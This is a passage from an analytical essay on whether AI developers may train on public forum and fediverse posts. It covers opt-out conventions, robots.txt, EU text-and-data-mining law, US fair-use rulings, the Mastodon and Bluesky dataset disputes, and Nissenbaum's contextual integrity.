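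An administrator can similarly block servers so that hers won't exchange posts with them, but she has to know about them first, and the block does not remove copies they already hold. Administrators often share their blocklists, and Hof (2026) reports in *Fediverse News* that PeerTube administrators can now subscribe to shared ones. A Mastodon server in the stricter "limited federation mode" exchanges posts only with servers its administrator has approved. That would keep the woman's story off most of the 40 servers, but it would also keep it from most of the patients who might need it.

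Mastodon's developers also ended anonymous access to the live stream of posts after a few services used it to collect material for search and lists of trends, according to a participant in *"Mastodon" cancelling streaming API access*.

Of the conventions described here, only server rules let a community give reasons and conditions. Most rules cover members' conduct, as in Mastodon's *Community Standards*, and an outside developer would have to find and read them. In August 2026, the research server datasci.social added the rule "Only human users" after attempted sign-ups by AI bots rose more than tenfold. Its administrator, Szell (2026), said that the bots "won't care" but that the rule is now explicit.

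| Convention | Who sets it | What it covers | Does it travel with a post? | Does it mention AI training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #nobot, #noindex | Member | Bots and search tools | With the profile only | No |
| noindex page tag | Member | Search results for that page | No | No |
| discoverable | Member | Directory and recommendations | With the profile only | No |
| indexable (FEP-5feb) | Member, or the server's default | Search of public posts | With the profile only | No |
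| Post visibility | Member | Who may see the post | Yes | No |
| Authorized fetch | Administrator | Requests from other servers | No | No |
| Server blocking | Administrator | Exchange with listed servers | No | No |
| Server rules | Administrator | Whatever the rule states | No | Only if the administrator adds it |

A developer could learn directly whether the woman objects to training only from the last row. A refusal of search is some evidence that she would also refuse training, but someone might dislike being found by strangers and still not mind having a few sentences used to train a model.

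### The research dataset of 2019

The best-documented dispute concerns a server rule. In 2019, researchers at the University of Milan published a dataset of more than five million public Mastodon posts for training and testing systems that detect inappropriate content. Each post was labelled by whether its author had hidden it behind a content warning. In January 2020, 44 administrators, scholars and users replied with *An Open Letter from the Mastodon Community* (2020).

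The letter quotes the rules of Scholar Social, a server for academics. Researchers who wanted to collect data there without each user's opt-in first had to send the administrator their protocol, analysis plan and ethics approval. This is a more detailed version of the illness forum's rule that researchers ask first. The signatories counted 10,487 Scholar Social posts in the dataset. The Milan team knew that terms differed between servers and observed that many used the standard text, but Scholar Social had written its own rules.

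The team had replaced user identifiers with scrambled codes but left in the data each post's address, which contained the user's name. It had also released everything under a licence that effectively places material in the public domain, although the posts belonged to their authors. The letter's signatories add that the team misread the privacy settings. They regard a followers-only post as an explicit refusal of copying, and say that "unlisted" lets a post circulate within Mastodon without consent to its release outside, although an outsider could not tell this from the word itself.

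The researchers had also misunderstood the labels. Mastodon users put content warnings on posts about illness, politics or food as a courtesy, and sometimes to hide the punchline of a joke. "Cauliflower" was prominent among the supposedly inappropriate words. Rochko said that a filter trained on these posts would remove all discussion of eye contact, alcohol, US politics and Star Wars.

Harvard's data repository had already withdrawn the dataset when the letter appeared. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which had published the paper, later removed it. AAAI's *Statement of Removal* (2022) gives as one reason that the collection and release of the data violated terms of service and privacy law. The university's ethics committee found breaches of European data protection law, because the paper printed a user's name and profile identifier. It also questioned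 the licence. A major publisher thus gave weight to a rule written in prose on a small server. But the team had made so many other mistakes that we cannot tell from this case what AAAI would have done about a properly anonymised dataset that broke only the server's rule.

Members of Social.coop, a cooperatively run server, discussed the affair in *Mastodon scraping incident* (2020). One member asked about terms and licences, "Who's it gonna stop?" Another answered that large companies with legal departments do not knowingly violate licences, but malicious actors would.

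### Bridges, search engines and imported posts

Later disputes were often about search. When a server began offering full-text search of other people's posts, Social.coop's members debated it in *A server is offering public full-text search of our posts*. Some welcomed the chance to find interesting people, while others worried about targeted harassment. One member had no strong opinion about the fediverse's norm against such search, but still thought it was wrong to break it and offer only an opt-out.

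The same question came up in 2024 over Bridgy Fed, a tool that carries posts between the fediverse and Bluesky. Its developer had planned to include people unless they objected. After protests he made it opt-in, and the tool stayed in operation. That year Maven, a new social network, imported over a million fediverse posts without notice and ran AI analysis on them to detect sentiment, according to Connected Places' *FR#154*. In both cases, members objected to having their posts moved into a new setting without being asked. Neither case involved training a language model, but this is also their core complaint about training.

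Holos Discover, a fediverse search engine that shut down in early 2026, had tried much harder to respect users' wishes. It indexed only public posts from accounts with "indexable" switched on, appeared openly as a follower, processed deletions immediately, and skipped locked accounts and those with an opt-out tag in their profile. Fediverse members then pointed out that many servers switch "indexable" on by default, so the flag often means only that an administrator kept the default. Lawenda found the same problem with opt-outs from AI training.

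Connected Places accepts this criticism but not the conclusion that every default means a lack of consent. An administrator may have switched the flag on because her community wants people to find it, and the protocol cannot record that decision. The article adds that about half a dozen ways of harvesting fediverse data offer no opt-out at all, and that hostility to careful projects pushes collection out of sight. This is a serious objection to how members have enforced their norms, though the article gives no figures on how much data anyone takes in those ways.

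### FediDB and the public API

In 2025 FediDB, a site that publishes statistics about fediverse servers, stopped crawling until it could read robots.txt. Every fediverse server has an API, a set of addresses from which other programs can request data. In the thread about this pause, *FediDB has stoped crawling until they get robots.txt support*, one member saw a public address of this kind as "an invitation to use it". The member argued that the fediverse's purpose is to connect people across platforms, and that developers should be free to find new uses for what servers offer. Mastodon's guide for developers gives this view some support, with a page called "Playing with public data".

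Another member answered that you can consent to federation without consenting to a bot that visits every address on your server. This member ran a server and wanted to know in advance about anything that increased its workload, even by one percent. A third doubted that robots.txt applied at all. The original definition of a robot is a program that follows links from page to page, and this member thought FediDB did nothing like that.

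The disagreement was narrower than its tone suggests. The member who described an open API as an invitation agreed that not every use is legitimate and that a proper crawler should read robots.txt, and thought FediDB could easily add support for it. The participants still disagreed about whether a use nobody had discussed beforehand should be allowed by default. AI training was once such a use, and people who see an open API as an invitation will be slower to see it as wrong.

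### The list of sites Meta was said to scrape

In August 2025 Drop Site News published a leaked list of roughly 100,000 websites and other addresses that it said Meta had scraped to train AI models. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the list bogus. We Distribute's *Is Meta Scraping the Fediverse for AI?* searched the 1,659-page document for the names of fediverse software and found 46 matches for Mastodon, 46 for PeerTube and 6 for Lemmy. This method misses every server whose address doesn't contain the software's name, and it may have counted a few unrelated sites that use one of these words.

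We Distribute answers the question in its title with "Almost definitely", which is stronger than the evidence supports. The list came from an alleged insider, Meta denies it, and a site's presence on it would not show that any post reached a training corpus. A server's absence from the list also proves little, because another server that was crawled may hold copies of its posts.

Administrators treated the report as a warning either way. In *Defenses against scraping, from Meta and others?*, one participant suggested that fediverse software could come with a sample robots.txt and tools that filter out bots. Another argued for making less content public, since people don't normally address a public square every time they talk to friends. The first agreed but noted that Mastodon, which most members use, does not let them post only to their own server. We Distribute's first recommendation was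 for servers to have terms of service. It conceded that these might have little effect on Meta, but said they would leave a record of what the community expected.

### Mastodon's terms of service

In June 2025, Mastodon's own organisation told users of the two servers it runs, mastodon.social and mastodon.online, that new terms would take effect on 1 July. It said in the email that training large language models on those users' data "is not permitted", according to Connected Places' *Fediverse Report*. The clause quoted in Neowin's *Mastodon updates terms of service to ban AI model training* is broader and does not mention AI. It forbids spiders, scrapers and other automated data-gathering tools, with exceptions for standard search engines, browsers, local caching and human review.

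Members objected within days, though mostly to other parts of the terms. These gave Mastodon a licence to members' posts that they could not revoke even by deleting their accounts, and required them to settle disputes through arbitration. It was also unclear whom the terms bound. Other servers that receive posts from mastodon.social also gather data automatically, and their administrators may never have seen the terms. Rochko admitted that the lawyers had no experience with federated platforms.

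Mastodon withdrew the text. Its note *Updating some legal features* (2025) says the process was on hold as of 20 June, so the ban probably never took effect. Kollmann (2026), in *Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers*, describes the first version as "effective July 01st, 2025". The 2025 note is more believable because it was written at the time, and because Kollmann herself writes that the servers had operated mainly under their rules and code of conduct until the 2026 announcement.

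The replacement took effect on 31 August 2026. Mastodon wrote it with Neil Brown, a British lawyer who knows the fediverse, and put a draft to its members the previous autumn. It applies only to people registered on the two servers, and Mastodon says it neither can nor wants to set rules for others. Kollmann's announcement covers users' responsibilities, ownership of content and federation, but does not mention AI training. Another update, due in December 2026, is to add service rules and an explanation of how moderation works.

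Brown's *Sample / template terms for fediverse instances* (2025) explains why terms for members are a poor place to ban scraping. Terms that try to bind people who merely interact with a server can easily conflict with how ActivityPub works, because the protocol exists to let strangers' servers interact. Brown understands why an administrator might want to forbid certain bots or scraping, and suggests a separate set of terms for outsiders, which he has thought about writing.

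## The case for relying on public access and published signals

A developer that wanted to respect rules like Scholar Social's would have to find and read a great deal of prose, and many people think it has no duty to do so. Some think anyone may learn from a public page, so training on it needs no permission (the public-access view). Others think a developer should honor explicit machine-readable refusals, such as a line in robots.txt, but need not follow wishes expressed in other ways (the published-signals view). Under the first view, a developer may train on the woman's story about coming off a drug because she posted it publicly, and under the second, it may do so unless the site has a machine-readable refusal.

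### Learning from public pages

OpenAI has argued the public-access view at length because The New York Times sued it in December 2023 for copying its articles. Its defence is fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

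OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes the dispute as being about "facts and knowledge belonging to everyone, for the benefit of everyone". The legal argument starts from the rule that copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts. A developer does copy the whole text, but it does so to let a program analyse it for patterns. The finished model serves purposes the original did not, and OpenAI says the model does not replace the original in the market. On this argument, a model may learn from the woman's post how long she took to come off the drug, just as any reader may.

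On 30 October 2026 OpenAI published "Fair use benefits everyone", a post with excerpts from 20 briefs that library associations, law professors, the US government and other outsiders had filed on its side. In one excerpt, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, a technology trade group argues that developers copy works to analyse them, not for anyone to consume. Rijo points out that the post mentions no brief on the publishers' side. It also omits one from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither party. Wikimedia agrees that training was probably fair use, but thinks that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers, as ChatGPT does, probably is not. Its position matters here because volunteers write the text it hosts.

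Supporters often compare training with reading, since nobody needs permission to read a public page and later write something of their own. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup accepted the comparison in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by book authors. He likened their complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce a flood of competing books. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the analogy because a model, unlike a schoolchild, can help one person produce countless competing works with almost no effort.

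The forum's members have a different reason to doubt the comparison. They expected human readers, who forget most of a stranger's story or retell it to a few people, whereas one model answers millions of people. OpenAI replies that its models have safeguards against repeating their training data, but these have not always worked. In a 2025 case about song lyrics, a Munich court found that answers to simple prompts could show whether a model had memorised a work, and it held that memorised text inside a model counts as a copy (Gesetze Bayern, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). A forum post that appears once is much less likely to be memorised than a famous lyric repeated on many sites.

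AI training is closer to search than to reading, since search engines also copy whole pages by machine. In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York let Google scan millions of books without permission so that people could search them and see short excerpts. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in an opposing brief that such cases differ from AI training and that developers can already buy licences for training data. Search results also lead readers to the source, while a model can answer without sending them there. The major search engines have long let site operators refuse through robots.txt, so anyone who relies on this comparison has a reason to offer the same choice for training.

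Researchers benefit from the public-access view even if these analogies fail. A July 2026 paper from MIT describes how scientists extracted methods for making materials from published articles and built a model that can suggest methods for materials outside its training data. If every author had to agree first, the training data would lack articles whose authors never replied. Archivists have the same problem with sites whose owners have died or lost interest. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, wrote in 2017 that robots.txt files meant for search engines do not necessarily suit archives, and that it had stopped following them on US government and military sites.

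In its statement to the court, the United States (2026) extends the research argument to language models as a whole. It warns that limiting them through a mistaken reading of fair use would hold back science, and cites as an example an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture in geometry. Copyhype's *Will fair use undermine the open web* (2026) answers that the Copyright Act tells courts to consider the effect on the market for the work, and that public benefit is only part of what they weigh. The government's argument also concerns the benefit of having language models, which is much larger than the benefit of including any one page. For example, OpenAI could almost certainly have disproved the conjecture without training on the illness forum.

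### Where US law stands

Anthropic and Meta both won on whether fair use protects training, in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* respectively, but the rulings are narrower than OpenAI suggests when it cites them as confirmation of that protection. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup allowed Anthropic to train on the books and to scan copies it had bought, but not to build a permanent library from pirated ones, and Anthropic later settled. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm, and he expected that in many other cases training without permission would be unlawful. He was mainly worried about market dilution, in which a model fills the market with works that compete with the originals without copying them. In its September motion, OpenAI (2026) argues that copyright law does not recognise either dilution or the loss of licence fees for training as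 a harm.

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan now has both arguments before him. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked him in September to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and that he accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November. Sag (2026) notes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Stein's ruling will be the first on the question in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes New York, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

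The government's support for OpenAI covers only the training stage. According to Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ chimes in on fair use and AI*, the government also warned that a ruling against fair use would help foreign rivals. The US Copyright Office was less definite in May 2025. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US government backs fair use for AI training in OpenAI copyright litigation*, the office said that whether training is fair use depends on the facts of each case, including where the material came from and what the model produces. The rulings so far favor developers, but no US court has decided a case about ordinary people's forum posts.

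On 15 December 2025, Judge Stein dismissed a claim by Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag and Mashable, that OpenAI had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by crawling its sites despite refusals in robots.txt. Ziff Davis remains a party to the case. The Act forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that effectively controls access to a work. Stein compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which does not control access to a lawn. RFC 9309 also states that robots.txt rules are not access authorization. But the decision concerns only one statute, and ignoring robots.txt may still matter under other laws.

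Written terms can have more force than robots.txt against someone who has accepted them. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that hiQ, a data company, had probably not broken the US computer-crime law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. The trial court later found that LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited the scraping, and hiQ settled. HiQ had accepted that agreement when it used LinkedIn for its own business. Someone who crawls the illness forum without an account has probably not accepted its terms.

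### Refusals that a machine can read

European law is closer to the published-signals view. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone, including companies, to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that looks for information such as patterns and trends. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the use in an appropriate manner, "such as machine-readable means in the case of content made publicly available online". Article 3 gives research organisations a similar permission that rights holders cannot withdraw.

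The EU's AI Act adds a duty for companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. They must have a policy for finding and obeying Article 4(3) refusals. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out what this involves. Signatories commit to

- collect only content they can lawfully access, without getting around paywalls;
- use crawlers that follow robots.txt;
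- obey other machine-readable signals that standards bodies have adopted or that are workable and in wide use;
- reduce the risk that their models produce infringing text or images;
- name a contact for complaints from rights holders.

The woman could use the complaints contact herself, since she probably holds the copyright in her post. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, but the duty in the Act still applies to it. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine or having its model withdrawn from the European market, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*.

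Few people defend machine-readable signals as a complete account of what developers owe, and the case for relying on them alone is mostly practical. The main reason is predictability. An operator and a developer can run the same parser on the same file and get the same answer before anyone copies a page. Prose terms leave more room for dispute, such as whether a ban on "bots" covers an archive. Machine-readable formats can have the same problem if they lack a common vocabulary, as Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* argues.

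A shared format also treats sites equally, because a robots.txt rule means the same thing on a newspaper's site as on a forum with 200 members. If developers acted on informal wishes instead, they would probably notice the wishes of communities with lawyers or press coverage first.

The size of the web is another reason to rely on machine-readable signals such as robots.txt. The Apertus team checked the robots.txt files of up to two million domains. If someone needed ten minutes to find and read each site's rules, two million sites would take about 333,000 hours, or roughly 167 years of full-time work. A program can check the files in far less time. This argument was stronger before language models could also read sites' written rules.

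Site operators can also usually make a refusal known more easily than developers can trace who wrote billions of pages. According to heise online's *AI Training*, German law requires the rights holder to provide the refusal in machine-readable form and whoever uses the content to show that they complied with it. This division is sensible for a publisher that runs its own site, but the woman cannot edit the file, so she does not have that easier option.

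Some defenders of fair use worry that machine-readable refusals already go too far. The digital rights group EFF objects that rights holders are trying to control fair uses through technical standards, among other means. A student who relies on Common Crawl loses every page whose operator blocked its crawler, CCBot, even for research that copyright law would allow.

### The German dispute over ordinary language

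German courts have disagreed about whether a refusal written in ordinary language counts as machine-readable. The dispute involves LAION, a non-profit that built a free dataset of 5.85 billion images paired with descriptions, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). In 2021, LAION's software downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from an agency's website to check whether the image matched its description. Kneschke sued. According to Hogan Lovells, the site's terms prohibited access by automated programs and activities such as scraping.

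The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 because LAION was doing non-commercial research. According to the headnotes in *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025), it made no difference that companies might later use the dataset commercially. But the court doubted that a company could have relied on Article 4, since the agency's refusal was probably valid. *Landmark Court Decision in the EU* reports the court's reasoning that an ordinary sentence is machine-readable because AI systems can work out what it means. The directive's introduction supports this by mentioning a website's terms as a place for refusals. It would also be inconsistent for a company to sell software that can read contracts but claim that it could not read a site's terms.

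In December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court also ruled for LAION, but it rejected this reasoning. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* reports that the court held a reservation in ordinary language was not enough in 2021. According to the summary in CEPIC's *German federal court to hear landmark AI training copyright case*, Kneschke had not shown that machines could read the reservation at the time. Since the court judged it by the technology of 2021, the same wording might be a valid reservation on a page that a company collects in 2026.

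The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard the case on 3 September 2026 and is due to announce its decision on 17 December. *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported after the hearing that the judges were poised to send questions to the EU's Court of Justice, including what counts as a machine-readable refusal, so the December decision may not end the matter.

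In that court's first case on generative AI, a Hungarian publisher sued Google over its use of news content for Gemini. dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026) reports that Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advises the court, thinks training mostly remains lawful but that Gemini's answers can infringe publishers' rights. His opinion does not bind the judges.

For the illness forum, copyright law in early December 2026 leads to roughly these results:

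| What the forum does | A company training in the EU | Non-commercial research organisations in the EU | A company training in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | May copy | May copy | Fair use decides |
| States its rule in ordinary language | Disputed | May copy | Fair use decides, though people who accepted the terms may be bound by contract |
| Refuses through robots.txt | Must not copy, on the prevailing view | May copy | Fair use decides |
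| Requires a login | Needs lawful access first | Need lawful access first | Bypassing the login may be unlawful |

### Permission as a condition of business

In October 2026 Meta tried to obtain permission by contract, through new business terms that would have let it "index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" websites associated with business accounts (Ortutay and Ciobanu, 2026, *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping*). Meta said it wanted accurate product information for its advertising and was not trying to scrape news sites. It removed the word "train" from the terms after legal experts warned that they could cover AI training.

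On 28 October the Oslo District Court suspended the terms at the request of 180 Norwegian media companies. Dagens PS's *Norsk domstol stoppar Meta* (2026) reports that the suspension will last until the court decides whether Meta was abusing a dominant market position. The companies said their only alternative to accepting the terms was to delete their accounts.

A São Paulo judge went further on 3 November, ordering Meta to stop collecting content for AI training from outlets in three Brazilian press associations or be fined one million reais a day. *Court orders Meta to halt training on Brazilian media content* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he ruled without waiting for Meta's response because the terms were due to take effect on 20 November. He also accepted that the damage would be irreversible once a model had learned from the articles. The fines could total 100 million reais,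 according to *Brazilian court bars Meta AI from using news content without publishers’ permission* (Garcia, 2026).

Both orders are preliminary. According to *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026), Meta paused the terms indefinitely on 5 November. The older advertising terms remain in force and already let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*).

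Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, said that Meta had implicitly acknowledged that it needs permission by writing these terms. This is weak evidence against the public-access view, because companies often seek permission to avoid a lawsuit even when they think they don't need it. The Norwegian case depends on market power, and neither court has made a final ruling on whether training on a public page requires consent.

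The dispute is a bigger problem for the published-signals view, because a refusal in robots.txt offers little protection if a company can override it through a contract that the publisher cannot afford to reject. The Norwegian publishers' association therefore wants Meta's new terms to require the company to respect refusals of scraping. It also wants any use of journalism in AI products to require a separate, voluntary and paid agreement.

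### Whether legality settles what is owed

If Stein rules for OpenAI on every point, he will have decided whether training harms the market for books and news articles, but the woman was never trying to sell her story. She objects that something she told other patients has reached people and been put to uses she did not expect. Copyright gives her little help even in principle, because it does not protect facts, and the forum's norm is about who may repeat the facts of someone's illness. Privacy law may protect her in some places. Her complaint is central under the theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from.

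A defender of public access can argue that people who post on an open forum could have chosen a closed one, and that public information is valuable because nobody has to approve what others learn from it. Suppose patients' posts show that a drug is much harder to stop than its manufacturer admits. A journalist or epidemiologist might need to use those posts whatever the forum's members think. This is a good reason not to give communities a legal veto over every use of what they publish, but it is a weaker defence of a commercial chatbot whose developer would lose little by leaving the forum out.

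Supporters of relying on published signals argue that honoring unwritten wishes requires someone to decide which ones count. European lawmakers chose a rule that applies to every company, while a developer that goes beyond it would be choosing among communities by its own judgment, and competitors could ignore the same wishes. This difficulty is real, and it excuses a developer that could not have known what a forum wanted, but not one that has read and understood the forum's rule.

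OpenAI does somewhat more than its legal argument requires. It maintains that US law lets it train on public pages, but says it has led the industry in giving organisations ways to express preferences about training. It describes these controls as part of its support for journalism, so it is unclear whether it considers them a duty or a courtesy.

### Whether silence can count as permission

Courts have sometimes treated silence online as consent. In 2006 a Nevada court ruled for Google against Blake Field, an author who objected to Google's stored copies of his pages but had knowingly left out the noarchive tag. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2010 that an artist who put her pictures online without blocking search engines had agreed to let them appear as thumbnails. According to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny*, LAION made a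 similar argument about Kneschke's photograph. The Hamburg courts, however, decided the case on the text-mining rules.

In both search cases, the use was familiar and the owner had a well-known way to refuse it, but neither was true of AI training in its early years. OpenAI introduced GPTBot in August 2023, after it had released GPT-4. An operator could have blocked CCBot before then, but would have needed to know that developers trained on Common Crawl's archive. The lack of an objection on a page from 2019 is therefore very weak evidence of what its operator thought of AI training.

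How much silence reveals today depends on how many objectors use the signals. Let q be the share of operators who object to training and s the share of those objectors who say so in a signal. If nobody else refuses, the share of objectors among the silent sites is

q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

Suppose 30 percent of operators object. Lawenda found that at most 2.1 percent of sites carried an opt-out where owners had to turn it on themselves, so at most 7 percent of objectors would have used it. Objectors would then make up at least 28.5 percent of the sites without an opt-out, close to their 30 percent share of all sites. If 90 percent of objectors used the signal, that figure would fall to about 4 percent, and a developer could reasonably take a missing opt-out as a sign that the operator did not object. The October policy token could bring usage closer to that level if operators learn about it.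 The share of objectors who actually use the signal, q, is unknown, and the formula describes operators, so it gives no estimate for the members of a forum.

A defender of the European rule can accept all this and reply that the permission comes from lawmakers, not from a site's silence. A refusal withdraws that permission, so a developer need not claim that a site has consented just because it hasn't refused. This is the stronger position, but the rule is only fair to people who have a realistic chance to refuse. The EU's Court of Justice addressed that concern in a 2016 case about a French scheme for digitising out-of-print books. Authors could opt out, but the court held that France could not infer their consent unless each author had actually been informed of the future use and how to prevent it. The decision does not directly limit Article 4, which is an exception to copyright and does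 not rely on the author's consent.

In May 2025, a Cologne court refused a consumer organisation's request for an urgent injunction to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court found that European data protection law allowed Meta to rely on its legitimate interests instead of asking for consent, partly because it had told users about its plans and given them a way to object. The woman on the illness forum has had no such notice from the developers that might train on her post, and she has no account with most of them through which she could object.

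## The case for honoring norms that no file expresses

A third view is that a developer owes something to the woman on the illness forum even though no file mentions her wishes. If members expect people to ask before repeating their stories, and the developer knows this or could easily find out, it should ask too. Few supporters would let a community veto every use of what its members post. They argue that people share things on certain terms and a developer needs a good reason to ignore those terms. Their most developed argument comes from the philosophy of privacy.

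### Contextual integrity

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A patient loses no privacy by describing a symptom to a doctor, but the doctor would breach the patient's privacy by telling the patient's employer, because the norms of health care don't allow it. These norms can be unwritten, and they differ between settings such as medicine, friendship and politics.

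Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it passes. She calls the terms the transmission principle. Consent is one such principle, and others include confidentiality, sale and legal compulsion. A change in any of the five can turn an acceptable flow into a breach. For example, a camera in a public square records only what any passer-by could see, but people in the square can no longer see who is watching them.

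Suppose a fan writes a story about two television characters and posts it on Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-profit, fan-run archive. A developer later trains a model on the story.

| | Posted for other fans | Used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The author, under a pseudonym | Whoever scraped the archive |
| Recipient | Readers, mostly fans who know the archive's customs | A developer, and indirectly the model's users |
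| Subject | The author, as far as the story reveals her | The same author |
| Type | A story with tags and notes | A sample of language |
| Terms | Free to read, with her name on it, and she can delete it | No notice, no credit and no easy way to withdraw it |

The text is the same in both columns, but the sender, the recipient and the terms have changed. The subject is harder to apply, because contextual integrity is about personal information and fictional characters have no privacy to lose. The author might have privacy to lose, since some fan fiction is sexually explicit and readers can learn a lot about a writer from it. But if she only minds that a company profits from her work, the theory doesn't capture her complaint very well.

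The theory also has a gap that matters for AI. If a platform trained a model on posts it already held, the posts would be put to a new use but would have no new recipient. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth element, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

A new practice that breaches an established norm is not necessarily wrong. Nissenbaum presumes that the norm is a reasonable compromise between different interests, then compares it with the new practice. She asks who gains and who loses, how the practice affects values such as fairness and free speech, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. The last question matters most on the illness forum. If patients expect their stories to turn up in a chatbot's answers, some will leave out embarrassing details or stop posting, and the next patient will learn less. But a setting's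 purposes can also weigh against its members' wishes. Nissenbaum accepts, for example, that health officials may sometimes override a patient's preferences to trace a disease.

She also anticipates the criticism that many norms are established only because they suit powerful people. She hopes her three questions would expose such norms, though the questions leave a lot to the judgment of whoever asks them.

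### Dependence, shared exposure and reciprocity

Authors also depend on others to express their refusals. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* points out that site-wide signals cannot easily express that some users agree to training and others don't. If the forum's operator ignores the woman's wish, he is partly responsible for what follows, but the developer decides what goes into the corpus and can still honor her wish.

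One member's consent can also expose others. If the woman's sister has the same inherited illness and agrees to the use of her own posts, she also reveals something about the woman. Separate facts can also reveal something unexpected when combined. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted a murder. Another man then greets the priest and says that he was his first confessor. Anyone who hears both remarks can work out that this man confessed to murder, which neither remark reveals on its own.

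A developer could ask everyone in a thread for permission, but they would rarely all agree. If 20 people wrote in the thread and each independently had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. Using only the posts of those who agreed would still expose people whom those posts quote or describe. This is a reason for the forum to decide as a group, through its moderators or a vote, while letting members keep their own posts out.

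The argument from reciprocity concerns what contributors get back. Site owners accepted search crawlers because search engines sent them visitors. *terms.txt* compares Cloudflare's counts of the pages each company's crawlers request per visitor it sends to a site. In mid-2026 the figure was about five for Google, in the high hundreds for OpenAI and just under 2,000 for Anthropic. The counts miss some visits from apps, training crawls aren't meant to produce visits, and Cloudflare sells tools for charging crawlers. The gap is still too wide for these problems to explain easily.

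Visitors are only one form of return. Many fans write for free because other fans do the same. According to techyes' *History of ao3 archive of our own fanfiction*, fans were angry at FanLib, a commercial site with 25,000 members, because they thought its owners wanted to make money from work that fans had always given away. The novelist Naomi Novik responded, "We need a central archive of our own", and the result was AO3. If a developer's model is useful to fans, that is some return, but the developer has chosen it for them and usually charges for the better versions.

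### The Bluesky datasets

On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, an employee of the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face, uploaded a dataset of one million public Bluesky posts for machine learning research. The posts came from Bluesky's firehose, a public stream of all activity on the network. According to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face*, he removed the dataset the next day and apologised, saying he had "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection".

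The posts included their authors' identities, and hundreds of people had complained. Larger datasets soon replaced this one. About a week later, 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* reported sets of two million, eight million and 298 million posts, and at least six more of various sizes. Some uploaders meant to provoke Bluesky's users.

The protest therefore worked on the one person who cared about the norm, and may have left more posts in circulation than before. Yan, a machine learning practitioner who found himself on users' blocklists, writes in *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* that any well-intentioned colleague could have compiled a similar dataset. That is probably true, and it suggests that many practitioners did not know what Bluesky's users expected. 404 Media also describes an earlier academic dataset of 235 million Bluesky posts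 whose creators anonymised it and explained how people could ask to have their posts excluded, so research on this scale does not require van Strien's approach.

In March 2025 Bluesky proposed "user intents", a way for users to say how they want their data reused. According to Connected Places, each account could allow or refuse four kinds of reuse: generative AI, bridging to other networks, bulk datasets and public archiving. The choice would apply to every app built on Bluesky's protocol. The default was "undefined", which left each project to decide how to treat people who had not chosen.

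Some users thought Bluesky was going back on its promise not to train AI on their posts, as BusinessGhana's *Bluesky users debate plans around user data and AI training* reports. The writer Molly White found this reaction strange, because others were already scraping the posts and the proposal would let users object. She criticized it for relying on scrapers' goodwill, and wanted Bluesky to acknowledge that the proposal would need enforcement.

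The proposal has since made little progress at the company. Neither Bluesky's *Protocol Check-in (Fall 2025)* (2025) nor its *AT Protocol Roadmap (Spring 2026)* (2026) mentions it, and the roadmap prioritizes posts that only selected people can see. In April 2026 a contributor to a community project wrote that the idea had "stalled within Bluesky PBC", the company behind the network.

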